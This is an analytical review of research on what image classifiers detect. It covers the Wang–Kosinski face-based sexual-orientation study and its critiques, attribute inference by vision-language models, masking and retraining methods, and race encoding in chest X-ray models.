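Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. All the people were White, and the study labeled them gay or straight by the gender of the partners they were looking for. An existing face-recognition network, VGG-Face, turned each cropped face into 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier then learned to separate gay from straight people using a compressed version of these numbers.

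The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and rose to 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges reached 0.61 and 0.54 on single photographs.

Wang and Kosinski covered small areas of the image one at a time and mapped how much each mask changed the prediction. The areas that mattered were mostly on the face, not in the background. This makes scenery an unlikely explanation, but the method cannot separate the shape of an eye from the eyeshadow around it. It can also miss redundant cues.

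A second classifier received only the distances between points that software had placed along the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and outline of the face. With five photographs per person, it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming is unlikely to explain the outline result, because people cannot easily change the outline of their face.

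They linked the result to the *prenatal hormone theory*, according to which unusual hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and facial development. If so, gay men should have somewhat more feminine faces and gay women more masculine ones. They claimed "strong support" for the theory in an early version quoted by The Conversation, while the published abstract calls the findings "consistent with" it. The study measured no hormones, so even a proven difference in face shape would be only indirect evidence.

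A high AUC also does not make such a classifier accurate in the general population. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) raises this objection, among others. Under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier with an AUC of 0.81 can be set to label 73% of gay men and 73% of straight men correctly. If 6% of men are gay, only about 15% of the men it labels gay would be gay.

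### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a January 2018 reply by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, started from the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had made for each group. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian. The average gay man had visible glasses, and the average straight man had more facial hair and darker skin.

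They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Many answers matched the average faces:

- Straight women wore make-up, and eyeshadow in particular, more often than lesbians.
- Gay men and women wore glasses more often and more often liked how they looked in them. Among women under 40, those attracted only to men wore more contact lenses, although both groups reported poor eyesight about equally often.
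- Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than men attracted to men. Under the age of 31, the difference was 75%.
- Men attracted only to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker skin without any effect of testosterone.

Guessing from eyeshadow alone, with a coin flip when both women or neither wore it, identified the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time. By the formula for yes-or-no features, this implies a 26-percentage-point gap in eyeshadow use between lesbian and straight women. Adding six questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised accuracy to 70%, close to the network's 71% for women. Guessing from height, a physical trait that does differ between the groups, was right only 51% of the time.

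The survey shows that visible habits differ enough to produce a score like the one for women, but not that the network used them. The comparison also leaves out men, for whom the network's score was higher, at 0.81. An answer to "Do you ever use makeup?" describes a habit that may not be visible in a particular photograph.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera angle as an explanation for the differences in distances between facial points. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, the measured outlines will differ between the groups even if the faces do not. The nostrils are more prominent in the average faces of straight men and lesbians, which fits this idea. VGG-Face does not cancel out such effects.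 A classifier using its output distinguished smiles from neutral expressions 92% of the time and identified which of 576 test faces were turned to the right without error.

This part of the reply was a hypothesis, supported by average faces and the authors' own selfies. Research on human judges supports the broader point about presentation. In one study, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

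### The replication and its 25-pixel faces

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated both classifiers on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and added one for heavily blurred faces. He shrank each cropped face to 5 × 5 pixels and trained a linear classifier on the resulting 75 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. These are the AUCs for one photograph per person:

| Classifier | Men | Women |
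|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face features | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Face at 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang list this as a successful replication. It confirms that such photographs contain cues to sexual orientation, but it does not settle the dispute about those cues.

Prediction from 25 coloured squares shows that not all the information is in fine facial detail, because eyelashes, skin texture and the exact line of the jaw are lost at that size. Leuner describes the blurred images as containing no information about the shape or size of facial features. This is doubtful, because the crop follows the face. A narrow face leaves more hair or background in the outer squares than a wide one, and a tilted head leaves more on one side.

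Most of the proposed explanations could still apply to the blurred images. A tan or foundation would change the central squares, a beard would darken the lower ones, and long hair would show along the sides. A lamp or a phone's flash would brighten the face relative to its surroundings, and face shape would alter the boundary between face and background. A new classifier could learn any of these cues, and it would be impossible to tell which from the AUC.

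Leuner also reduced each face to a single pixel, and a classifier trained on that colour did barely better than chance. Overall brightness or tint is therefore not enough for accurate classification. The useful information seems to lie in how colour and brightness vary across the picture, and hair, beards, lighting and face shape could all produce that variation.

The websites could also be a cue. Leuner's first dating site had too few gay users, so he added one site for gay men and one for gay women. These two sites supplied 90% of the photographs he downloaded of gay men, 93% of those of gay women and none of those of straight people. If the final selection kept these shares, a classifier that could recognise the website would have an AUC of about 0.95 without using the face. The actual scores are far lower, so the classifiers did not recognise the site reliably. But Leuner mentions that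 sites may compress images differently. He also included people of any race and country, so skin colour could be a cue if the sites' users differed in racial mix. Wang and Kosinski avoided much of this problem by using only White Americans from one site.

Some people may also have appeared in both the training and test sets. Leuner split the photographs randomly into 20 parts and describes no step to keep each person's pictures together. By his counts, about half the photographs of women and a third of those of men show someone who appears in at least one other photograph in the collection. When one of these photographs was tested, any other photograph of the same person had a 95% chance of being in the training data, and VGG-Face is designed to recognise the same face in different photographs. The overlap may therefore have raised the scores, particularly for women, although a linear classifier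 cannot memorise thousands of people perfectly.

### The controls for head pose, beards and glasses

Leuner tested the camera-angle hypothesis by correlating sexual orientation with three angles of the head, which face-analysis software had estimated:

| Angle | Correlation, women | Correlation, men |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down (pitch) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Tilt towards a shoulder (roll) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
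| Left or right (yaw) | 0.03 | −0.01 |

He concludes that head pose is not correlated with sexual orientation, although all but one of these correlations are statistically significant. They can be converted into AUCs. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a separation of

*s* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

Pitch alone would give an AUC of about 0.56 for women, well short of the 0.72 from facial points, and 0.52 for men. Differences in how high people hold the camera therefore explain little of the result in this collection. Leuner had excluded photographs with a pitch of more than 10 degrees, which may have weakened the correlation, but the classifiers still worked without those photographs.

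Men's head tilt matters more than its correlation of 0.16 suggests, because that corresponds to an AUC of 0.59. Tilting the head does not change the distances between facial points, so it cannot explain the second classifier's score. It could contribute to the other two scores, since it changes what falls into each square of a blurred image and probably some VGG-Face features. Leuner checked the angles only one at a time. Settling whether tilt contributes would require retraining on photographs with the same distribution of all three angles in both groups.

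Leuner balanced the data for facial hair and for glasses, though only for men. In each case the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.67, and he infers that neither feature alone explains the predictions. That is correct, but the small drop does not show that the classifier ignored facial hair. In this collection, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, so facial hair alone gives an AUC of 0.565. If the classifier had made full use of facial hair and it was independent of the other cues, removing it would have lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.67, the same drop Leuner found.

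The test for glasses could not have shown anything, because gay and straight men wore them equally often, at 20%. Among women, 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but that left too few straight women with glasses for a balanced test. Make-up, which was so informative for women in the survey, also remained uncontrolled, whereas researchers had labelled mascara in the infrared eye images and could train on images without it.

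Leuner also tested all three classifiers on pairs of selfies from the reply to Wang and Kosinski. The reply's three authors had each posed twice, changing the camera angle along with their glasses, facial hair or make-up. Each classifier gave both pictures of a person the same label. Leuner puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, assuming that the predictions were independent, but they were not, because both pictures showed the same face, often with similar lighting, clothes and background. A label can also stay the same when its underlying score changes a lot, and three people are too few to support a general conclusion.

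### Vision-language models and hidden faces

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Users can ask it about a person's gender or occupation without training it to predict either. Researchers who study these models usually hide part of a photograph and compare the model's answers before and after.

Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, asked two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, eight personal questions about 736 photographs of famous landmarks. They repeated the questions after blurring or masking objects that might give away private information. Each answer received a score for how much personal information it seemed to reveal. Hiding the objects sharply reduced the score for the question about gender. Answers about location changed less, because buildings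 and other geographical clues remained visible. Answers about marital status appeared to reveal more once the objects were hidden, which Chaudhari and colleagues suggest may be due to the models inventing answers.

That last result points to a weakness in the measure, which counts personal content in an answer whether or not it is true. A wild guess can therefore count as a leak, and a vague reply as protection. The fall for gender means the model offered less information about it, but the model might still have guessed correctly if required to answer. An AUC calculated from known labels, as in the COCO experiments, would avoid this problem.

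Chaudhari and colleagues cite earlier research in which vision-language models also inferred attributes such as location, occupation and interests from images without people, with accuracy of up to 77.6%. Like the COCO backgrounds, a room or a street contains cues that remain when a face is hidden.

*GeoBiaset* (2026) measures the effect of blurring faces more directly, although for a different task. The researchers inserted people of different ethnic groups into photographs and found that this made GeoCLIP, a model that estimates where a picture was taken, less accurate. Blurring the inserted faces recovered 8.8% to 11.7% in accuracy for five of the groups and less for White people, but most groups still showed a substantial loss. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to clothing, skin outside the face, body and pose. Some of it could also come from the inserted person covering part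 of the scenery, whatever the person's ethnicity.

When the face is hidden, a model may also fall back on a default answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) includes a control for this. The researchers generated pictures of faceless figures in 15 occupations, and a person checked that none showed visible signs of gender. They asked four open models to guess whether each figure was male or female, then asked again without a picture. If a model answers "male" both times, its answer isn't evidence of a gender cue in the image.

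Removing images altogether greatly reduces accuracy when the images show a person. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared what models inferred from synthetic social-media posts with and without their pictures. Several models identified sex with more than 95% accuracy when they had the pictures, and Gemini reached 99.8%, but the models were much less reliable with the text alone. The comparison does not separate the effect of the face from that of clothes, hair or setting, because the pictures were either shown in full or left out.

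*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that a Gemini and an OpenAI model consistently declined to say whether a person in a photograph was gay or straight. Yet image-editing models from the same two companies often complied when asked to make a face "look gay" or "look straight". The researchers started from 1,002 computer-generated faces and told the models not to add people, flags or symbols. New classifiers then separated the "gay" from the "straight" versions with 83% to 88% accuracy. When the researchers randomly split the images from a single instruction into two halves, accuracy stayed near 50%, as expected by chance. The overall finding held in further tests that controlled for background, zoom and facial expression.

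The faces are not of real people, so these classifiers cannot have detected anyone's sexual orientation or exposure to hormones. Datta and colleagues measured only how consistently the models draw a stereotype that probably exaggerates any difference between real people. But the result shows that classifiers can exceed 80% accuracy using visual conventions alone, even when both versions start from the same face.

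## Testing on degraded images or retraining on them

A classifier may score lower on degraded images only because they differ from the images it was trained on. Retraining it on degraded images may lead it to rely on a different cue from the original classifier. The choice between these designs can matter a lot, as the contrast between retraining on filtered chest X-rays and testing on blurred ones suggested.

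### An example with two cues

Suppose half the patients in a test set belong to some group, and the images contain two cues to membership. Cue A correctly indicates membership for 95% of patients and cue B for 90%. The original model uses only A. If an experimenter removes A from the test images, the model's accuracy falls to chance, which is 50%. If the experimenter instead trains a new model on images without A, it learns B and reaches 90%. The new model's accuracy shows that the images contain B, but not that the original model used it.

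The score on intact images does not settle this either. If the two cues fail independently, a model that has learned both does best to follow A whenever they disagree, so it is also right for 95% of patients. Yet another model might have learned both cues but give every patient the same answer when the images look unfamiliar. These are the accuracies of all three:

| Original model | Intact images | A removed from test images only | New model trained without A |
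|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only A | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Uses A and B | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses A and B, but gives one answer for all unfamiliar images | 95% | 50% | 90% |

As with the two bright spots, the retrained model's score doesn't depend on what the original model learned. The test-time score identifies the model that still works without A, but the model that never learned B and the one that fails on unfamiliar images both score 50%, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

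Retraining does at least divide the loss into two parts. The old model loses 45 points when A is removed, while the retrained model scores 5 points below the old model's original score. Those 5 points reflect the information that disappeared with A. The other 40 reflect information that was still in the images but that the old model did not use, for one reason or the other.

### Filtered photographs

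Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, measured both kinds of loss with the same filters. Their low-pass filter for CIFAR-10 had a radius of 11 on images of 32 × 32 pixels, which keeps about 37% of the frequency coefficients. A second filter deleted about 10% of the coefficients at random, using the same random pattern for every image. They chose both settings so that people could still recognise the objects. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version of the photographs and tested it on all versions. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

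| Trained on | Intact test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass images | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered images | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The low-pass filter raised the error of the network trained on intact photographs by 18 points, but a network trained on low-pass images had an error only 2 points higher than the original network's error on intact ones. Retraining therefore avoided about 90% of the added error, so that share was not due to lost information. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Jo and Bengio used a much harsher filter that kept about 5.5% of the coefficients. Filtering only the test images raised the error from 1.9% to 8.3%, while retraining on filtered images brought it down to 4.9%, avoiding only about half of the added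 error.

Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn superficial regularities of a dataset instead of abstract concepts. The low-pass results are equally compatible with networks that use fine detail because it helps to identify the objects. The random filter gives better evidence that networks make errors because the filtered images are unfamiliar. It leaves most waves intact at every level of detail, so it is unlikely to remove a cue completely, yet it more than doubled the error of the network trained on intact images. Retraining reduced the error to 5.9%.

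### Blacked-out regions

Masks can also bias predictions towards particular classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. As more squares were removed, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most predictions had little to do with the object in the photograph. If the masks had only removed information, the network would more often have confused the object with something similar. Jain and colleagues call this distortion *missingness bias*.

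With a vision transformer, an experimenter can leave out squares of the photograph instead of painting them black, because the model labels each square with its position and can process any number of them. A small transformer tested this way mostly kept its original predictions, even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. The transformer was also less affected than the ResNet by blacked-out squares, so its advantage comes partly from its design and partly from leaving squares out rather than blacking them out.

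Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half the squares missing from every training image. The ResNet became much more stable, but the transformer hardly changed. Leaving squares out of a trained transformer's input therefore comes close to removing information without making the image unfamiliar, and it doesn't require retraining the model. The race classifier in *RadDiff* is a vision transformer, so researchers could test it this way. The method can remove regions but not frequencies, and the gaps can still reveal an outline, as lung masks do.

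In a classifier with only two or three labels, missingness bias would appear as a shift towards one group. Such a shift lowers accuracy, but if every image's score moves by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order. A uniform shift therefore can't explain the large falls in AUC on noisy and blurred X-rays, although unfamiliar noise could still change the order of the scores. Bobeldyk and Ross reported accuracy when they blurred infrared eye images at test time, so a uniform shift may explain part of the fall they found.

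Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in medical images. They blacked out parts of brain scans given to a vision transformer that detected tumours, and it increasingly answered "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. The skew persisted when they avoided masking the centre of the scan, where tumours were most likely. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact images:

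bias = sum over classes of *p*′ × ln(*p*′/*p*)

Here *p* is the share of intact images that the model assigns to a class and *p*′ is the share of masked images. If a model finds a tumour in 50% of intact scans but only 10% of masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. A value of zero means the shares are equal. A mask that hides tumours should make a good model classify more scans as healthy, but the formula counts this as bias too.

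Sridhar and colleagues' remedy leaves the original model unchanged and adds a linear correction to its outputs. They fit the correction so that the output for a masked image matches the model's output for the intact one. With three classes, the correction has only 12 parameters. They report that on medical data, including CheXpert X-rays, it often does as well as retraining the model or changing its architecture, and they infer that much of the bias is a superficial distortion of the output.

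Such a correction could help with the two-cue problem. If a model has learned both cues but unfamiliar images shift all its scores in one direction, a correction can shift them back and restore accuracy to 90%. If the model never learned B, its output contains no information about B, so no correction can raise its accuracy above 50%. Retraining would give 90% in both cases. A correction also can't repair scrambled internal features, and it normally can't change the AUC of a classifier with a single score.

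### Retraining after most of the pixels are gone

Retraining a model on degraded images can recover much of the accuracy lost to the degradation. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of these images correctly, compared with about 77% of intact ones. New networks trained on the degraded photographs reached 63.5%.

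The random removal was the baseline for ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of saliency maps. For every training and test image, the researchers computed a saliency map and replaced the pixels it ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. If a map marks the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. Many popular methods failed this test, and only two methods clearly passed, both of which combine several noisy maps.

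Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one that produced the saliency map, and that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant inputs are gone. They defend retraining with an artificial example. Each case has 16 features, generated by

*x* = *a* × *z*/10 + *d* × *η* + *ε*/10

The label depends on whether *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of *a* are nonzero, so the other twelve features contain no information about *z*. They contain only *η*, noise shared by all the features, and *ε*, small noise that differs between them. When the researchers removed these twelve features from the test data, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the four informative ones. They conclude that testing without retraining makes the twelve uninformative features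 look important.

However, the original model does use those features. The weights of the best linear model are proportional to

*w* = *a* − *d* × (*a*·*d*) / (*d*·*d* + 0.01)

where *a*·*d* is the sum of the products of the entries. For the twelve features, *a* is zero but *w* generally is not. The model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative features. A retrained model can do the same with the four remaining features, which contain the noise in different proportions. The test without retraining therefore gives the right answer about what the original model uses, and ROAR gives the right answer about what a new model needs.

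The shape of the removed area matters as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species after removing either scattered pixels or one rectangle, both chosen at random:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
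| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a scattered tenth of them still gives a rough picture of the whole image, which makes the 63.5% on ImageNet less surprising. The regions of a chest X-ray are also redundant, since blacking out a ninth of the image in one block hardly changed the AUC for race.

Song and colleagues also blurred the saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it merges scattered pixels into patches. It improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A large drop in accuracy after retraining can therefore reflect the shape of the mask rather than the importance of what it covers. Comparisons between regions need masks of similar size and shape.

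### High accuracy from a few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, selected pixels for the opposite purpose, to find out how few a network needs. Starting from an intact CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% remained. That is about 51 of 1,024 pixels. For comparison, they also kept 5% of the pixels at random. These are the accuracies for one type of network, ResNet18:

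| Pixels kept | Network trained on intact images | New network trained on images with the same share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | – |
| 5%, selected with the network | 95% | 95% |
| 5%, random | 10% | 51% |

Four people who saw the selected pixels averaged 19% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, a new network trained on a selected tenth of each photograph's pixels reached 71% accuracy. The pixels that were enough for the original ImageNet network to classify an image often lay near the borders, outside the object, and for traffic lights they were in the sky.

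The results show that the selected pixels are sufficient for the network's prediction, but not that the network relies on them in an intact photograph. The search favours pixels that keep the network confident when everything else is masked, so the selection can reflect odd reactions to masked images. The networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on whole photographs. The selection also depended heavily on the network used. One ResNet18 reached 95% accuracy on the pixels selected with it, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same photographs reached only 26% on those pixels.

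The new network's 95% is also an unreliable measure of how much information the pixels contain. The old network's prediction guided which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal that prediction, and a new network can learn to read it from them. Random positions cannot reveal the label, so the 51% accuracy on randomly chosen pixels is the fairer estimate of what 5% of the pixels contain. That is still five times the accuracy of guessing.

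### Noise in one frequency band at a time

*Critical-band masking* keeps the whole image and adds noise within a narrow range of frequencies. Researchers developed it to study hearing and later used it to study how people read letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 people with 76 networks on the same task, using grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs of 16 kinds of object. The noise came in four strengths and seven frequency bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide.

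For each band, the researchers found the strength of noise at which accuracy fell to 50%. A lower threshold means that recognition is more sensitive to noise in that band. They fitted a bell curve, which they call the observer's channel, to the seven thresholds and measured its width. The human channel was one octave wide, covering for example the range from 28 to 56 waves across the image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, covering a 5-fold to 63-fold range of frequencies. Very coarse and very fine noise therefore disrupted the networks but hardly affected people.

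Subramanian and colleagues interpret the channel as the frequencies an observer uses to recognise objects. For networks, it could also reflect a lack of experience with noise. Even without noise, the results depended strongly on how familiar the images were to the networks. When the researchers did not rescale the pixel values to match the training data, only 20 of the 76 networks classified more than half of the noise-free images correctly. The researchers also note that, in people, removing frequencies from an image gives different results from adding noise at those frequencies. A network's sensitivity to noise in a frequency band is therefore only indirect evidence that it uses information in that band.

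The method would still be useful for chest X-rays, because it tests an existing network and produces a threshold for each band. Banerjee and colleagues added noise at all frequencies at once and at a single strength, which gives no information about individual bands. Repeating the test band by band on the original network would give a profile to compare with the retrained networks' scores. If noise between 125 and 150 disrupted the original network most, for example, it would probably be using fine detail that was less useful to the retrained networks than coarse structure.

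### Controls

Testing the old model and training a new one with exactly the same degradation is the most useful control. The two scores together narrow down the explanations:

| Old model on degraded images | New model trained on degraded images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Small loss | The old model did not need the removed property |
| Large loss | Small loss | A good cue remains, but the old model had not learned it or failed on unfamiliar images |
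| Large loss | Large loss | Most of the usable information is gone |
| Small loss | Large loss | Something went wrong in retraining, such as too little data |

The combination in the last row points to a fault. The old model's result shows that the information is still there, so a new model of the same design should be able to learn to use it.

The main demographic studies rarely applied both designs to the same degradation:

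| Study | Degraded only at test time | New models trained on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, chest X-rays | Noise, blur, lung masks, saliency masks | Frequency filters, resolution, patches, brightness clipping |
| Coyner and colleagues, retinal vessels | – | Thresholds, binary maps, skeletons |
| Bobeldyk and Ross, infrared eye images | Blur | Crops, very small images |
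| Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, infrared eye images | – | Masks over the lashes |
| Meister and colleagues, everyday photographs | – | Masks, resolution, removal of colour |
| Wang and Kosinski, faces | Small masks | – |
| Leuner, faces | – | Faces of 5 × 5 pixels |

Bobeldyk and Ross came closest to comparing the two approaches, because blurring and shrinking both remove fine detail. Accuracy on race fell a lot when the test images were blurred but only a little when the model was trained on tiny images, which suggests that a good cue to race remained without the fine detail.

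Training one model on many kinds of degradation takes less computation than retraining for every setting. A network that Jo and Bengio trained on all three versions of the photographs did nearly as well on each version as a network trained on that version alone. Carter and colleagues randomly masked a fifth of the pixels in training and test images. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on clean images but rose by 5 to 6 points on images with other kinds of damage, such as motion blur. None of the demographic studies appears to have used this control. It would make degraded images familiar to the model, but it could also change which cues the model relies on. In the two-cue example, training on images in which A is sometimes missing would reward the model for learning B, which the original training did not.

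Researchers can compare several ways of filling a masked region without retraining the model. Jain and colleagues did this with LIME, a method that switches regions of an image off at random and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. With eight different fill colours, LIME's lists of important regions for a ResNet-50 agreed hardly more than random lists would. Such disagreement is a clear sign that the fill affects the results, but agreement does not rule out bias, because black, average colour and random colours all produced similar missingness bias. Blurring the region produced less bias but left some of its content visible. In the X-ray patch experiments, Banerjee and colleagues used only black, though retraining made that choice less important.

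Measuring a second label under the same degradation shows whether the damage is specific to the attribute. If blur lowers the scores for both race and pneumonia, it has probably caused general damage. If only the score for race falls, blur may have removed a cue to race. When Sutariya and Petersen made this comparison with retrained disease classifiers, cropping to the lungs reduced race information more than the diagnostic score. A second label doesn't replace retraining, though. In Bobeldyk and Ross's blur test, accuracy fell much further for race than for sex, even though tiny images still contained good cues to race.

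Banerjee and colleagues did not report disease scores for their degraded X-rays. They had already trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in the same collection, so they could have tested it on the noisy and blurred images without any new training.

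## Information in the image and information the model uses

Nearly all the experiments so far tested models that researchers had trained to predict a demographic attribute. Hospitals have little use for such models. The practical concern is that a model trained to detect disease might also pick up race or sex and let it influence the diagnosis. That concern involves three separate claims:

- **Prediction:** the image contains enough information to predict the attribute.
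- **Encoding:** a model trained for another task carries the attribute in its internal features, so that a second classifier can read it from them.
- **Use:** the model's decisions depend on that information.

Retraining a race classifier on filtered or cropped X-rays tests whether race can be predicted from the information that remains. To learn which cues an existing race classifier uses, researchers can degrade only the test images. Neither experiment involves a disease model, so neither shows whether such a model uses information about race. Researchers could degrade the images they give to a disease model, but blur and masks also remove signs of disease, so a changed diagnosis would be weak evidence that the model uses race.

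A small example shows how encoding and use can come apart. Suppose a disease model has two internal features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a researcher later finds that race can be read from them too:

disease score = *x*₁ + *x*₂

race score = *x*₁ − *x*₂

If a model's disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the race score is *x*₁ − *x*₂, a patient with features 3 and 1 has a disease score of 4 and a race score of 2. Changing the features to 4 and 0 doubles the race score but leaves the disease score at 4, so the model encodes race without using it. If the disease score were 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ instead, the same change would raise it from 7 to 8, although race is equally easy to read from the features in both cases.

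### Reading race from a disease model

In their 2022 X-ray study, Gichoya and colleagues tested whether networks trained for other tasks encode race. They froze a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. The AUC was 0.83 to 0.90 when they used a network trained to re-identify patients. They concluded that disease models risk incorporating racial cues into their decisions.

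Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that this test cannot show use. They repeated it with four versions of DenseNet-121, including one trained only on ImageNet photographs and one with random, untrained weights. These are the AUCs for race on CheXpert:

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
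|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to recognise race in them. Yet race could be predicted just as well from its features as from those of the disease model. General-purpose features such as edges and textures evidently preserve much of the information in the image, and the new last layer learns to predict race from them. The scores in the top row are therefore not evidence that training on disease made the network sensitive to race. They are not evidence against it either, because two networks can encode race equally well even if only one uses it to make predictions.

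### Does the disease model use race?

Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that a disease model uses race information by training one network to predict disease, race and sex together. This did not improve disease detection, which suggests that race adds little to the diagnosis. But as they acknowledge, a network that already recognised race would not gain from the labels either. The AUC for race prediction was on average about 0.17 higher with the joint network than with the frozen disease model, so the disease model at least encodes race much less strongly than it could.

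They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the network's 1,024 internal features vary most. The main direction in the disease model separated patients with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) from those with no finding. The only significant racial difference along this direction was between Asian and Black patients, but Black patients differed clearly from both other groups along the second direction. The model's last layer can draw on all 1,024 features, so a small influence of race could easily be absent from a plot of the main directions.

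The third approach was to resample the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease. Before resampling on CheXpert, the disease model wrongly labeled 23% of Black patients who had a finding as "no finding", compared with 20% in the other groups. After resampling, the rate was 20% for all three groups. The model still detected a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%) or Asian patients (80%).

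Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model uses race, and they mention errors in the diagnostic labels as another possible cause of such differences. But the result for effusion is what one would expect if the model did use race. In their MIMIC-CXR data, 16% of images of Black patients show an effusion, compared with 27% of images of other patients. By the formula for yes-or-no features, knowing only whether a patient is Black would give an AUC of 0.54 for effusion. The image model has an AUC of about 0.90, so knowing race could hardly improve it.

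For an individual patient, though, the effect could be considerable. The odds of effusion are about half as high for Black patients in these data. If the rest of the image implies a 50% chance of effusion for a non-Black patient, a model that made full use of race would estimate about 34% for a Black patient with an otherwise identical image. If both patients had an effusion and the decision threshold lay between those two values, the model would miss it only in the Black patient.

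### Removing image content from the disease model

Besides evening out contrast and cropping to the lungs, Sutariya and Petersen trained disease classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images with everything beyond a margin around the lungs and heart blacked out. To measure encoding, they trained a new race layer on each frozen classifier. These are the results on CheXpert:

| Treatment | AUC for race | Average AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
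|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropped to a box | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking lowered the race score most but also made diagnosis noticeably worse. Cropping lowered the score about half as much, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning. That recommendation goes beyond their evidence, because they measured how much information about race the model encodes, not whether it uses that information in diagnosis.

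The last column is closer to what matters for patients, and its values do not rise and fall with those in the first. Masking removed the most racial information but did not narrow the difference between groups. Evening out the contrast narrowed that difference slightly, although it did not affect encoding. These changes are small and have no error margins, so they may be due to chance. They don't support the idea that less encoding means fairer diagnosis.

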